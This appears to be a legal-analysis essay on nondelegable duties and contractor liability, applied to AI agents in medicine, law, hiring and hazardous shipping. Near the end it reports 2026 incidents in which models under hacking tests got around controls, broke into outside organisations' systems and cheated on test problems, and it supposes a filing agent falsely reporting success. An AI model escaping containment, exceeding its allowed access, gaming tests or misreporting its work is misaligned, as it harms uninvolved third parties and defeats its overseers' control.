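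For more than a century, courts held that cruise lines were not liable for negligent medical care on board. In 2014 a federal appeals court departed from that rule, partly because telemedicine let the companies supervise care from shore. In cases about alleged assaults by Uber drivers, judges have treated the company's phone messages, passenger ratings and automated limits on refusing rides as evidence of control. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also told banks to monitor outside call centres and debt collectors. Some laws make large firms liable for what outsiders do without any finding of control.

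Van Loo describes the trend as piecemeal, and the US Supreme Court has sometimes resisted it. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a mixed-race couple alleged that an estate agency's salesman had discriminated against them. The Court applied ordinary vicarious liability rules and refused to extend liability to the agency's owner. That left the couple with claims against the salesman and a financially troubled company, neither with enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

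Van Loo's evidence is strongest for large companies with lasting power over the businesses they use. R has little such power over an operator that its sub-agent found a second earlier, and F may not worry about losing one retailer's business. A marketplace that lists thousands of freight agents would fit that description better, because it could collect complaints and remove careless operators.

Courts might also recreate the problem by treating monitoring itself as control, since a firm could then reduce its liability by monitoring less. Van Loo would instead focus on the ability to monitor and punish, and would also consider a company's size and market share. A firm doesn't lose any of these by choosing not to monitor, although it can still design a system that never gives it the ability to monitor.

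### Making the hirer check who can pay

A narrower remedy would make a firm liable when it hires a contractor that cannot pay damages. In *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977), a federal appeals court predicted that New Jersey would let a victim recover from the hirer of an insolvent contractor if the hirer had required less insurance than was usual in the trade. The hirer would owe the difference between the contractor's cover and a reasonable amount. If F had $50,000 of cover and $300,000 was reasonable, R could owe up to $250,000. In 1984, Sykes knew of no other court that had adopted the rule.

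Sykes considers the approach promising but distrusts its reliance on trade practice, because a whole industry might use contractors who cannot pay. That danger is greater in a new market with no settled practice. Sykes would excuse the hirer only if allocating the risk by contract is expensive and the hirer has no cheap way to keep the contractor careful.

Software could make the necessary checks easy. Sykes suggests that taxi drivers could display a sticker proving they had insurance, so that passengers would not have to ask. A signed agent card could likewise prove an operator's cover, and R could set its sub-agent to reject any operator without adequate cover. T's cover is harder to check, because R's software may never detect that F uses T. R could require F to guarantee its suppliers' cover, but R would also have to set the sub-agent to refuse the booking if F did not agree.

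## What is a nondelegable duty?

Under the control test, a firm can reduce its liability by giving up the right to direct a contractor's work. A nondelegable duty remains however little control the firm has. The name is slightly misleading, because the firm may still hire a contractor to do the work. But if the contractor is careless, the firm is liable to the victim as though its own staff had done the job.

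Nondelegable duties are exceptions to the rule that a hirer is not liable for harm caused by an independent contractor. The exceptions are so numerous that a Minnesota court said in 1937 that the rule mattered mainly "as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". Judges developed the exceptions case by case, for several reasons.

### Digging beside a neighbour's house

An English landowner hired a contractor to pull down a house and build a new one with deeper foundations. The work undermined the ground that supported the house next door. In *Bower v. Peate* (1876), the court held the landowner liable for the contractor's failure to protect that house.

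McCleary's *Liability of an Employer for the Negligence of an Independent Contractor* quotes the distinction the court relied on. An owner can leave a job to a contractor if it will harm nobody when done properly. But if the job will damage a neighbour's property unless somebody takes precautions, the owner must make sure that somebody does. The US Supreme Court had reasoned in much the same way in 1862, after a contractor left a hole uncovered in a Chicago pavement and a passer-by fell in.

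American courts turned this idea into the peculiar risk doctrine. Justice Kennard explains its purposes in the California Supreme Court's *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993). An injured neighbour or bystander should not have to depend on the contractor's solvency. If neither the hirer nor the victim did anything wrong, it is fairer for the hirer, who wanted the work done, to bear the loss. Liability also gives the hirer a reason to care about safety.

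A "peculiar" risk is "a special, recognizable danger arising out of the work itself". It does not have to be unusual or especially large. According to *Clarifying the Peculiar Risk Doctrine* (Welsh, 1988), the risk must be inherent in the work, go beyond the ordinary risks of such work, and be foreseeable to a reasonable hirer. When a risk meets these conditions, the hirer is liable even if the contract required the contractor to take every proper precaution.

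Courts have had trouble applying these requirements. McCleary contrasts two Missouri cases about shop and theatre signs. In one, a contractor was lowering an electric sign over a pavement when it fell on a pedestrian. McCleary lists this among cases of dangerous work. In the other, a worker taking down a muslin sign pulled too hard on a nail, fell off his ladder and landed on a passer-by. The court held this work was not dangerous enough for the rule to apply.

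Legal authorities can disagree about a hirer's liability even on the same facts. In 1915 the California Supreme Court held that a building's owner was not liable when a contractor's unsecured bucket of paint fell from a raised platform onto someone below. According to Welsh, the American Law Institute later used those facts in the Restatement (Second) of Torts as an example of a risk for which the hirer *is* liable.

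### Brakes that failed without warning

Ramona Rath had a garage overhaul her car's brakes. About three months later, the brakes failed as she pulled up behind Kathleen Maloney at a traffic signal, and she hit Maloney's car. The garage had fitted a hydraulic hose badly, and it had rubbed against a wheel until it burst. A mechanic would have noticed the problem, but Rath had no way of knowing about it.

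In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), Chief Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court held Rath, a car owner, liable for her garage's negligence. State law required drivers to keep their brakes in good working order, and he held that an owner could not transfer the duty to take care in maintaining them to a mechanic. He reasoned that the owner gets most of the benefit from using the car, chooses the garage, and can insist on one that is able to pay for its mistakes. She can also buy insurance, which he considered a proper part of the cost of driving.

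Maloney had also asked for strict liability, which would have made Rath pay even if nobody had been careless. Traynor refused, giving the example of a pedestrian who stumbles on broken pavement, causing one driver to swerve across the road into another who is speeding. A court that abandoned negligence would need new rules to decide who owed what to whom in such a case, and he thought only the legislature could supply them.

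The difference between a nondelegable duty and strict liability mattered in *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), a companion case the California Supreme Court decided the same day. Another driver's brakes had failed because of a bad soldering job, but nobody knew who had done it or when. Traynor sent the case back so that the driver could try to prove that the defect was there before he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection would not have found it. If he proved both, neither he nor his mechanics would have been negligent, and he would owe nothing. He had the burden of proving this defence, which strict liability would not have allowed.

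### Court papers in the wrong hands

A patient named Kleeman wanted to sue her doctor for malpractice, and the deadline was days away. Her lawyer prepared the papers and gave them to an agency that delivers court documents. The agency's process server arrived in time but handed the papers to the doctor's secretary instead of the doctor. The court later dismissed the case for improper service, and by then the deadline had passed.

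Kleeman sued her lawyer, but the lower courts ruled against her because the lawyer did not control how the process server worked, which made the server an independent contractor. Judge Titone, writing for the New York Court of Appeals in *Kleeman v. Rheingold* (1993), accepted that the server might be a contractor but held that the lawyer had a nondelegable duty to the client to take care in serving the papers.

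Titone reasoned that a mistake at this step can make a client lose even a strong case. Clients also tend to assume that the lawyer, or someone the lawyer directs, will do everything needed to start a lawsuit. Even a client who knows about the outside agency is unlikely to realise that using it could protect the lawyer from liability. A firm with its own process servers would be liable for their mistakes under respondeat superior, so Titone saw no good reason to excuse a firm that used outsiders.

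Judge Bellacosa agreed with the result but wanted a narrower reason for it. Kleeman had also claimed that the lawyer chose an agency with a poor reputation and neglected a filing that would have added 60 days to the deadline. Bellacosa thought those claims were enough to let the case proceed, and feared that the majority's reasoning would make lawyers liable for every specialist they hire. The majority replied that its ruling covered only clients' claims over the service of papers that start a lawsuit. New York courts have since applied the ruling to a lawyer who left the filing of a lawsuit to another lawyer, so Bellacosa's worry had some basis.

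### Sorting the exceptions

The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists the exceptions in §§ 410 to 429, and Welsh counts 24 of them. McCleary had earlier divided the cases by whether the hirer was personally at fault, and that division makes the Restatement's list easier to follow.

| Basis of liability | Main sections |
| :- | :- |
| The hirer's own fault | Careless instructions (§ 410), choice of contractor (§ 411), inspection (§ 412), failure to arrange special precautions (§ 413), use of retained control (§ 414) |
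| Dangerous work | Peculiar or inherent risks (§§ 416 and 427), work in public places (§ 417), upkeep of equipment that could kill or seriously injure (§ 423) |
| Duties set by law | Safeguards that a statute or regulation specifies (§ 424), activities that need a public franchise (§ 428) |
| Duties to people who depend on the hirer | Upkeep of land and buildings (§ 422), services that the customer reasonably believes the hirer is providing (§ 429) |

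The sections in the first row are not really exceptions, as Titone observed, because the hirer is liable for its own carelessness, which the victim has to prove. Under the sections in the other rows, the victim can recover from a hirer that did nothing wrong.

The groups overlap. Traynor thought that both § 423 and § 424 pointed to a nondelegable duty in *Maloney*, since bad brakes are dangerous and the law required good ones. Sections 413 and 416 also apply to nearly the same situations. Under § 413, a hirer who arranged no precautions against a peculiar risk is liable for its own failure. Under § 416, a hirer who did arrange them is liable for the contractor's failure. Welsh concludes that the outcome is the same whichever section a court uses.

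Duties set by law are usually the easiest to identify. In one Missouri case, a city ordinance required a temporary shed over the pavement during the construction of tall buildings, and the builder could not pass that duty to a contractor. In another, a contractor looking after a stretch of railway line left a grindstone beside the track. The stone frightened a horse, which injured the claimant. The court held the railway liable under a statute that required it to clear undergrowth. McCleary doubts that the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident. The statute's purpose matters because § 424 protects only the people for whose safety the law requires the precaution.

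### The rule in the law of agency

Section 7.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency states the doctrine in a general form. A principal that has a duty to protect another person, whether under a contract or another rule of law, "cannot avoid liability by delegating performance of the duty", and this holds "whether or not the delegate is an agent".

The last words matter because "principal" might otherwise suggest that the rule covers only legal agents. For example, a garage that fixes a customer's brakes does not normally act on the customer's behalf or under the customer's control, so it is not a legal agent, but the customer can still have a nondelegable duty. Titone quoted a similar definition from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which the duty-holder answers for care "by anyone" to whom it entrusts the duty. Both definitions were written with people and companies in mind, and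 a court would have to decide whether the rule also covers work that a firm gives to software.

Section 7.06 does not identify the duties it applies to, so a court must first find that a contract, a statute or an earlier case required the defendant to protect the victim. The ordinary duty to act carefully is not enough, because if it were, the contractor rule would disappear.

### Children, patients and others in a firm's care

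English law has a more exact test for one type of nondelegable duty. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. An independent business had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, and neither worked for Essex County Council, which was responsible for the school. Her lawyers argued that the council was liable if either had been negligent, but two lower courts rejected the argument before any trial.

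The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) reinstated the claim. Lord Sumption put aside the older English cases about highways and dangerous work. He found that the remaining cases had five features in common:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for protection. Prisoners and care home residents are other likely examples.
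2. The claimant and the defendant already had a relationship before the careless act. It put the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and it gave the defendant a positive duty to protect the claimant from harm.
3. The claimant has no say in whether the defendant performs that duty itself or through others.
4. The defendant has handed a third party some function that is an integral part of the duty, along with the custody or care of the claimant that goes with it.
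5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, not in some side matter.

This test includes control over the claimant, but not control over the contractor. Sumption wrote that the defendant is liable for the contractor's work "in spite of the fact that he may have none". He relied partly on a 1982 Australian case about an injury at a school. The state of New South Wales ran the school and employed the teachers, and the national government could not direct them. The national government was still liable because it had taken on the duty of providing the school.

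What the defendant undertook to do often decides whether it is liable. A council that only has to arrange and pay for transport to school is not liable for a careless taxi firm. The British Ministry of Defence was not liable for mistakes at a hospital where it had arranged treatment for soldiers' families, because it had never undertaken to treat them itself. A hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's error in testing a tissue sample for someone who was not its patient. In the collecting bank cases, American courts similarly distinguished a bank that agreed to collect the money from one that agreed only to pass the papers on.

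Lady Hale defended the result with an example of three girls, each hurt by a careless swimming teacher. Amelia's private school has a contract with her parents. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers. Clara's school is free and hires an outside business to teach swimming. Without a nondelegable duty, only Amelia and Belinda could sue their schools. Lady Hale doubted that an ordinary person would see why Clara should be worse off, since all three have to attend school, do as the staff tell them and accept whatever arrangements the school makes.

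Sumption did not think the ruling would place an unreasonable burden on schools. Until fairly recently, their own staff had done most of the work they now outsource, and the authorities had been vicariously liable for those staff.

The High Court of Australia has also applied this reasoning to property damage. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), a fire spread from the authority's premises and destroyed goods that another company stored next door. The court held that a person who brings a dangerous substance or activity onto premises under their control has a nondelegable duty to the neighbours. It reasoned that people outside the premises are especially vulnerable because they cannot control what happens inside. A business can therefore count as vulnerable in Australia, although Sumption's first feature would probably exclude it in England.

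### When the delegate does harm on purpose

The swimming teacher in *Woodland* was allegedly careless. It is harder to decide whether a firm with a duty to ensure that others take care should also pay damages when its delegate commits a deliberate crime.

In 2003 the High Court of Australia held that a school authority's nondelegable duty does not extend to sexual assaults on pupils by teachers. Victims could still claim vicarious liability, but the court made that harder in *Bird v DP* (2024) by confining it to employers, and priests are not usually employees of their dioceses. English courts also allow claims over relationships "akin to employment". Legal Theory Blog's *Yuvaraj on Undue Judicial Restraint in Bird v DP* (2026) describes an article in which Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the Australian majority worried too much about certainty and gave too little weight to policy.

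On 11 February 2026, the High Court reached a different result through nondelegable duties. According to Clyde & Co's *A New Frontier for Institutional Liability* (2026), the claimant, known as AA, sued the Catholic diocese of Maitland-Newcastle in New South Wales, alleging that a priest had sexually abused him several times in 1969, when he was 13. An appeal court had ruled against him because of *Bird*. The High Court held that the diocese owed him a nondelegable duty, which the priest's abuse breached. Kennedys' *Scope of Non-Delegable Duties of Care Refined* explains that this overturned the 2003 decision.

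Dawes and Jankiewicz (2026), in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church*, note that the new rule makes an institution liable for a delegate's crime only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and the institution had assumed responsibility for the victim. The delegate need not be an employee. Go To Court's *High Court Finds Catholic Church Liable* adds that a New South Wales statute still limits the damages.

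*AA* shows how much the choice between the two doctrines can matter, although it does not bind courts in England or the United States. The court in *Bird* looked at the priest's relationship with the diocese and found no employment, whereas in *AA* it looked at the diocese's relationship with the child.

### Must the delegate have been careless?

Unless the harm was deliberate, the victim normally has to show that somebody was negligent. Kleeman won her appeal but still had to prove that the process server had been negligent, and that she would have won her case against the doctor without the server's negligence.

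Judges disagree about whether the defendant is liable for the contractor's wrong or for its own. In *Privette*, Kennard described the peculiar risk doctrine as "in effect a form of vicarious liability", and the drafters of the Restatement took the same view of §§ 416 to 429. On this view, the hirer's liability derives from the contractor's wrong. Sumption, by contrast, considered a nondelegable duty to be the defendant's own, so the defendant itself is in breach if the contractor works carelessly.

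Usually the victim recovers the same amount either way. The difference matters when the person who did the work owed the victim no duty of care and so committed no tort. Sumption quoted an earlier English judge, Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who thought a hospital could still be liable in that situation, because careless treatment by its staff can breach the hospital's own duty. On the American description, a court might find no wrong for which the hirer could be liable. The same problem would arise if the delegate were a program.

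### Incidental carelessness

A hirer is usually not liable for a contractor's collateral negligence, which is carelessness in a detail outside the risk the duty covers. In the Restatement's illustration, a contractor is hired to dig a hole, and the hirer would expect it to use a bulldozer or picks and shovels. If the contractor uses explosives instead and injures someone, the hirer is not liable unless it had reason to expect explosives.

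The line is hard to draw, and the California Supreme Court has called it "shadowy". In one of McCleary's Missouri cases, a gas company hired a contractor to deliver iron pipes along a street. The contractor was left to decide whether to block the pipes so they couldn't roll. The court treated blocking them as a detail of unloading, and the company was not liable. But a different judge could easily have decided that rolling was the main danger of leaving pipes in a street.

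### The contractor's own workers

Franklin Privette was a schoolteacher who owned a duplex. He hired a roofing firm after checking its references, licence and insurance. The firm's foreman told a worker, Jesus Contreras, to carry buckets of hot tar up a ladder, and Contreras fell and burned himself. He received workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work without proof of fault, and then sued Privette under the peculiar risk doctrine.

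Most states did not allow such claims. California had allowed them since 1962, until its Supreme Court unanimously rejected them in *Privette*. Workers' compensation already pays the injured worker, and the hirer indirectly contributes because the contractor's price includes the cost of that insurance. The compensation law also protects the employer from any further claim, so Privette, the hirer, would have owed more than the firm that caused the accident and could not have made it reimburse him. The court added that allowing these claims would penalise people for hiring experts instead of giving dangerous work to their own inexperienced employees.

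The California Supreme Court extended this limit in *Tverberg v. Fillner Construction Co* (2010). Fillner, the general contractor at a fuel depot, hired a firm to build a metal canopy. That firm passed the job to another, which hired Jeffrey Tverberg, a self-employed builder with more than twenty years' experience. On his second day, he fell into a hole that another subcontractor had dug for a concrete post. He had twice asked Fillner's supervisor to cover the holes.

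Tverberg did not have to be covered by workers' compensation, so the main reason for the decision in *Privette* did not apply to him. The court still rejected his peculiar risk claim. The chain of contracts had given him control over how to do his part of the work and responsibility for doing it safely, so he was not the kind of innocent outsider the doctrine protects. The court did not decide whether Fillner was liable for its own carelessness if it had kept control over safety at the site.

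### Who bears the loss in the end

A firm that pays for a breach of a nondelegable duty can usually try to recover the money from the contractor who was at fault. Lord Blackburn, who decided several of the early English cases, said that a hirer could bargain for an indemnity, but that the bargain could not reduce what the hirer owed the victim. Under California law, the hirer has a right to indemnity even if the contract doesn't mention it. Lawyers facing malpractice claims over failed service of process have asked New York courts to make the process servers pay or contribute.

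If the contractor can pay, the doctrine mainly saves the victim from having to find and sue the right company. It matters much more when the contractor is insolvent. Suppose a contractor causes $400,000 of damage and has only $50,000. Under the ordinary rule, the victim loses $350,000. With a nondelegable duty, the hirer pays the victim in full, recovers at most $50,000 from the contractor, and bears the rest. The hirer therefore has a strong reason to choose contractors with enough insurance, which is one of the advantages Traynor saw in the doctrine.

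### Does the label explain anything?

Critics object that "nondelegable" describes the result of a case without explaining it. A court can choose to make the hirer pay by calling the duty nondelegable, or excuse the hirer by calling the worker an independent contractor. Titone nearly admitted this in *Kleeman* when he wrote that there are "no clearly defined criteria" and that the answer depends on policy. Under the formula that American courts quote most often, a duty is nondelegable if it is too important to the community for the hirer to transfer, and judges can easily disagree about which duties are that important.

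The reasons in *Privette* and *Maloney* do not fully answer the objection. Almost every hirer benefits from the work, chooses the contractor and can buy insurance, and almost any contractor might turn out to be insolvent. If those reasons were sufficient, they would justify abolishing the contractor rule. They do not explain why a car owner should be liable for a mechanic's negligence while a shopkeeper is not liable for an electrician's.

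Glanville Williams, an English legal scholar, made a similar complaint in 1956 about judges who declared a hospital's duty nondelegable without saying why. He also thought that only the person at fault should pay. Contractors were often richer than the people who hired them, and he doubted that the occasional insolvent contractor justified such complicated rules. Hale replied in *Woodland* that large organisations now outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance.

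The best answer to the complaint about the label is that the duty exists before the defendant decides who will do the work. A school must look after a child from the moment it accepts her. A car owner must keep the brakes in order whether or not she uses a garage, and a landowner must not remove the support from a neighbour's house. In each case the law has already given the victim a claim to protection by a particular person, and that person's choice of staff or contractors should not weaken it. The shopkeeper, by contrast, has no special duty to passers-by that he could evade by hiring an electrician, unless the wiring is dangerous or a statute regulates it.

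This explanation works well for duties set by statute and for people in a defendant's care. It is less convincing for dangerous work, where the hirer and the victim may be strangers until the accident. Sumption called the English cases of that type "anomalous" and thought their distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary hazards might need to be reconsidered. A firm can usually find out in advance whether a regulation requires a safeguard or whether it has taken someone into its care, but it is much harder to predict whether a judge will regard a contractor's job as especially dangerous.

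## Which uses of AI agents should carry a nondelegable duty?

The clearest authority on this question is an example in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement. An NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for the defect, because diagnosis is integral to the healthcare the trust has taken responsibility for providing.

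The taskforce added this example after its January 2026 draft, which covered vicarious liability but, as Mills & Reeve notes, did not address nondelegable duties. Under the draft's reasoning, the trust would have been liable for a radiologist who used the tool carelessly, but not for the tool's own mistake. The final version adds that a trust that has paid the patient can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

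Without a nondelegable duty, the patient would have poor alternatives. The legal information service i-law describes one, a claim that the trust was negligent in contracting with its AI supplier. The patient would need the supplier's evidence and the trust's audit data to prove this, and i-law suggests treating this claim as a last resort.

American courts disagree even about when a hospital is liable for outside doctors. In *Jackson v. Power* (1987), the Alaska Supreme Court held that a hospital had a nondelegable duty to provide competent emergency care, so it was liable for a doctor who worked there as an independent contractor. The state legislature later excused hospitals that tell patients the doctor is a contractor, provided the doctor has enough insurance. Courts in many other states ask whether the hospital let the patient believe the doctor worked for it. The Alaska court's reasoning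 could easily extend to software that a hospital buys, but a test based on what the patient believed would be harder to apply to software.

### Five questions about a use

The hospital example and the older cases suggest five questions to ask about any use of AI agents:

1. Did the firm already owe a duty to protect an identifiable person before it decided how to do the work?
2. Does that person depend on the firm, with no say in who or what does the work?
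3. Is the work dangerous to others unless somebody takes precautions?
4. Does a statute or regulation specify who must take the precaution?
5. Is the company that does the work likely to be unable to pay for the harm?

A use does not have to meet all five criteria, but the duty must arise from an existing relationship, dangerous work or a statute. Dependence and a contractor's inability to pay can't create a duty, but they are reasons for keeping it with the firm.

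The questions are about the job, not the technology. If a hospital has undertaken to read a patient's scan, it owes the same duty whether it gives the scan to a radiologist, an outside clinic or a chain of six AI agents.

### Patients and clients

Medical care meets most of the criteria. The hospital has accepted the patient, who usually cannot judge a diagnostic tool or insist on a different one. In England, the duty probably exists already, although the Statement is not binding. The duty covers only what the hospital has undertaken to do. If a hospital's website merely links to another company's symptom checker, the hospital has not agreed to diagnose the people who use it.

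Legal work can meet the same criteria. Suppose a law firm tells its agent to file a client's claim by Friday. The agent passes the job to a filing company's agent, which reports success although the court has rejected the document. The client relied on the law firm, could not see the handoff and may have permanently lost the claim. If the filing company's staff were careless, a New York court would probably hold the law firm liable under *Kleeman*, which concerned a similar failure to serve court papers.

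The Legal Statement mainly applies ordinary professional negligence to lawyers. According to Mandagere, lawyers are expected to investigate and test an AI system, understand it, supervise its output and tell the client they are using it. Telling the client does not excuse a lack of care. But a firm that took all these steps and still missed the deadline might not be liable in negligence, so a nondelegable duty would give the client more protection.

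A reasonable proposal would extend the duty to the steps that the client hired the professional to complete, such as filing a claim or submitting a tax return on time. That would go beyond *Kleeman*, but it would not make professionals liable for every outside specialist or reference tool. Extending the duty to everything a professional does would go too far. For example, an accountant who consults a commercial tax database has not promised that every entry in it is correct.

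### Job applicants and tenants

The duty in hiring and housing comes from statute. Discrimination laws apply expressly to employers and landlords, and applicants cannot choose which software screens them.

Some US courts already treat a landlord's duty not to discriminate as nondelegable. In *Walker v. Crigler* (1992), a federal appeals court held a property owner liable for his manager's discrimination, even assuming he had wanted her not to discriminate. In *Meyer v. Holley*, the Supreme Court later declined to impose such a duty on a person who merely owned or ran the company at fault. The Court did not decide whether a landlord can avoid liability by hiring a screening company, so the liability of landlords who use AI agents remains open to argument.

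*Mobley* concerns whether a vendor of hiring software can be liable. A nondelegable duty would also make the employer liable for the vendor's screening, even if the employer did not know how the software ranked applicants. There is a good case for this, because the employer chose to let the software reject applicants and the applicants had no way to object. The duty should cover the decision to reject an applicant, but not every mistake the vendor makes, such as losing the applicant's data.

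Software's lack of intentions also causes less trouble in discrimination cases than in accident cases, because US law allows some claims without proof that anybody meant to discriminate. These disparate impact claims challenge neutral practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group.

### Dangerous goods

Shipping hazardous goods is dangerous and regulated in detail. US federal rules require whoever offers hazardous materials for transport to classify them. But under these rules a shipment can have several "offerors", each responsible for the tasks it performs or is required to perform. An offeror can rely on information from another unless a reasonable person would know it was wrong.

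A retailer such as R could therefore argue that a freight company took over the classification. Under the rules, a court would have good grounds to find that R kept the duty, but it wouldn't have to. A regulator could settle this by stating that the company whose goods are being shipped always remains liable to people harmed by a wrong classification.

The danger of the work supports the same conclusion. Lithium batteries can start a fire unless somebody classifies and packs them properly, so shipping them resembles the excavation in *Bower v. Peate*. A shipment of shirts would not meet this criterion, so R could leave it to a contractor in the ordinary way.

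### Agents that can break into computers

Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed how AI agents can harm organisations that have no connection with the agents' work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of several models' hacking abilities. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. In July they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems. They were largely trying to cheat on test problems they could not solve. OpenAI called the incident evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

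Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped with the tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published the report.

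The victims had no earlier relationship with either developer, so a duty would have to come from the danger of the work, which is considerable. A hacking test harms nobody if it stays inside its test environment, but it puts outsiders at risk if it doesn't. They can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful tester, because they don't know the test is taking place.

A nondelegable duty to contain such agents would have helped most in the Anthropic incidents. Anthropic and Irregular could each have argued that the other should have checked the connection. Under that duty, a victim could claim the whole loss from Anthropic, which would then work out with Irregular how to divide it. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is an engineering policy, not an admission of liability, but a nondelegable duty would have much the same effect.

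OpenAI ran its tests on its own systems, so its liability would depend more on how careful it was. An OpenAI team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant the agents' actions were, and the tests resumed. A victim suing for negligence would probably rely heavily on that failure to share information.

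No established nondelegable duty covers these breaches. The Restatement's rules on dangerous work concern physical harm, but the agents took data and passwords. Computer crime laws prohibit unauthorised access, but *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes it as an open question whether a company is exposed to liability under the main federal statute when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

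English law is somewhat clearer. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Since July 2026, a company running similar tests would find it hard to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. Mandagere reports that the taskforce also compares autonomous AI with a child, because a child's deliberate act usually does not relieve a careless adult of liability.

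In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, which had not sued at that point. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the group alleges a violation of California's computer crime law and wants court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The European Commission is also considering the matter, and could open investigations in December and fine OpenAI and Anthropic up to 3% of their annual sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither a court order nor a fine would compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

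### Routine scheduling

An agent that books flights and moves dentist appointments meets none of the criteria for a nondelegable duty. If it books the wrong day, its user may lose the price of a ticket and the dentist may lose an hour's income. The user has no special duty to protect the dentist, the work is not dangerous, and no statute regulates it. Contract law can deal with most of these losses.

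Whether a use of an AI agent should carry a nondelegable duty can depend on the job the agent does, even when the software is the same. If a hospital's scheduling agent cancels an urgent cancer scan, the hospital still has its duty to the patient, because arranging the scan is part of the care it undertook to provide.

| Use | Law today | Proposal |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Medical care | Duty probably exists in England; US states differ | Cover diagnosis and treatment that a hospital undertakes to provide |
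| Legal and other professional work | New York has a duty for serving court papers | Cover the steps that a client hires a professional to complete |
| Hiring and housing | Some US courts recognise a duty in housing; unsettled for hiring | Cover automated decisions to reject applicants |
| Hazardous goods | Arguable from the regulations and the danger | State in regulations that the owner of the goods keeps the duty |
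| Agents able to break into computers | No established duty | Create a duty to contain them |
| Routine scheduling | Ordinary contract and negligence rules | No new duty |

### What if nobody was careless?

A nondelegable duty usually makes a firm liable only if the delegate was negligent, and software cannot be negligent. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin include the delegate's negligence in their summary of the English rule. But the taskforce's hospital example involves a defect in a tool, and the taskforce does not explain whether anyone must have been careless.

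*AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, agrees that the trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the tool. But it expects that if a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong result, the defendant would argue that there was no breach of duty and the claim must fail.

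Both accounts can be right if the developer's staff were careless. The trust would then be liable for their negligence, however careful its own staff had been. The difficult case is when the trust and the developer both took reasonable care and the tool still missed a tumour.

A court could keep requiring that a person was negligent. This would follow the older cases, but the patient would recover nothing in the difficult case, where no person was negligent. Even when the developer was careless, the patient might struggle to prove it. American courts could help by shifting the burden of proof, as in *Clark v. Dziabas*, where the driver had to prove that neither he nor his mechanics had been negligent. Mandagere reports that the taskforce thinks English courts might read the evidence in the victim's favour if a developer failed to record information it should have kept.

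Another solution is to make the trust guarantee the tool's output. This is easy to apply, but it amounts to strict liability and could discourage hospitals from using better tools. Suppose careful radiologists miss 12 tumours in every 100 and a tool misses eight. A hospital that used the tool would pay for all eight, while one that relied on careful radiologists might pay for none of the 12, so hospitals would save money by keeping the less accurate method. Yet the taskforce thinks that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an effective tool, so the law would both encourage and discourage its use.

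A third solution is to ask whether a careful human could have produced the same result. The European expert group proposed a similar comparison as a substitute for vicarious liability. The comparison fits nondelegable duties better, at least in England, because judges there describe the duty as the hospital's own. A court could therefore assess the diagnosis without deciding whether the software had a duty.

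English medical law already has a suitable standard. A doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. A court could ask experts whether a responsible radiologist might have read the scan as the tool did.

| Rule, if no person was careless | Tool misses an obvious tumour | Tool misses a tumour that a careful radiologist could miss |
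| :- | :- | :- |
| A person must have been negligent | Trust does not pay | Trust does not pay |
| The result must match careful human work | Trust pays | Trust does not pay |
| The trust guarantees the result | Trust pays | Trust pays |

The comparison with careful human work is the best of the three, because it leaves the patient no worse off than if the hospital had used a person. One drawback is that the hospital gets no credit when the tool does better than people. A tool might find tiny tumours that most radiologists overlook but miss a large one because the scanner was unusual, and the hospital would still have to pay for that miss. But the law treats a brilliant surgeon who makes one careless mistake the same way.

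The expert group recognised that the standard would also have to rise as software improves. If nearly every hospital has a tool that finds a certain kind of tumour, missing one should not be excused just because an unaided radiologist might have missed it too.

Comparing an agent with a human can be useful even when the agent does something as unusual as breaking into a stranger's computer. Professional security testers agree on which systems they may attack, and a careful tester stays within those limits. Someone told that everything was a simulation might reasonably be misled for a while. But Anthropic thinks that in one of its incidents, a human would probably have realized from the lengths the model had to go to that this was no longer just a test. On that view, the model's conduct fell below the human standard.

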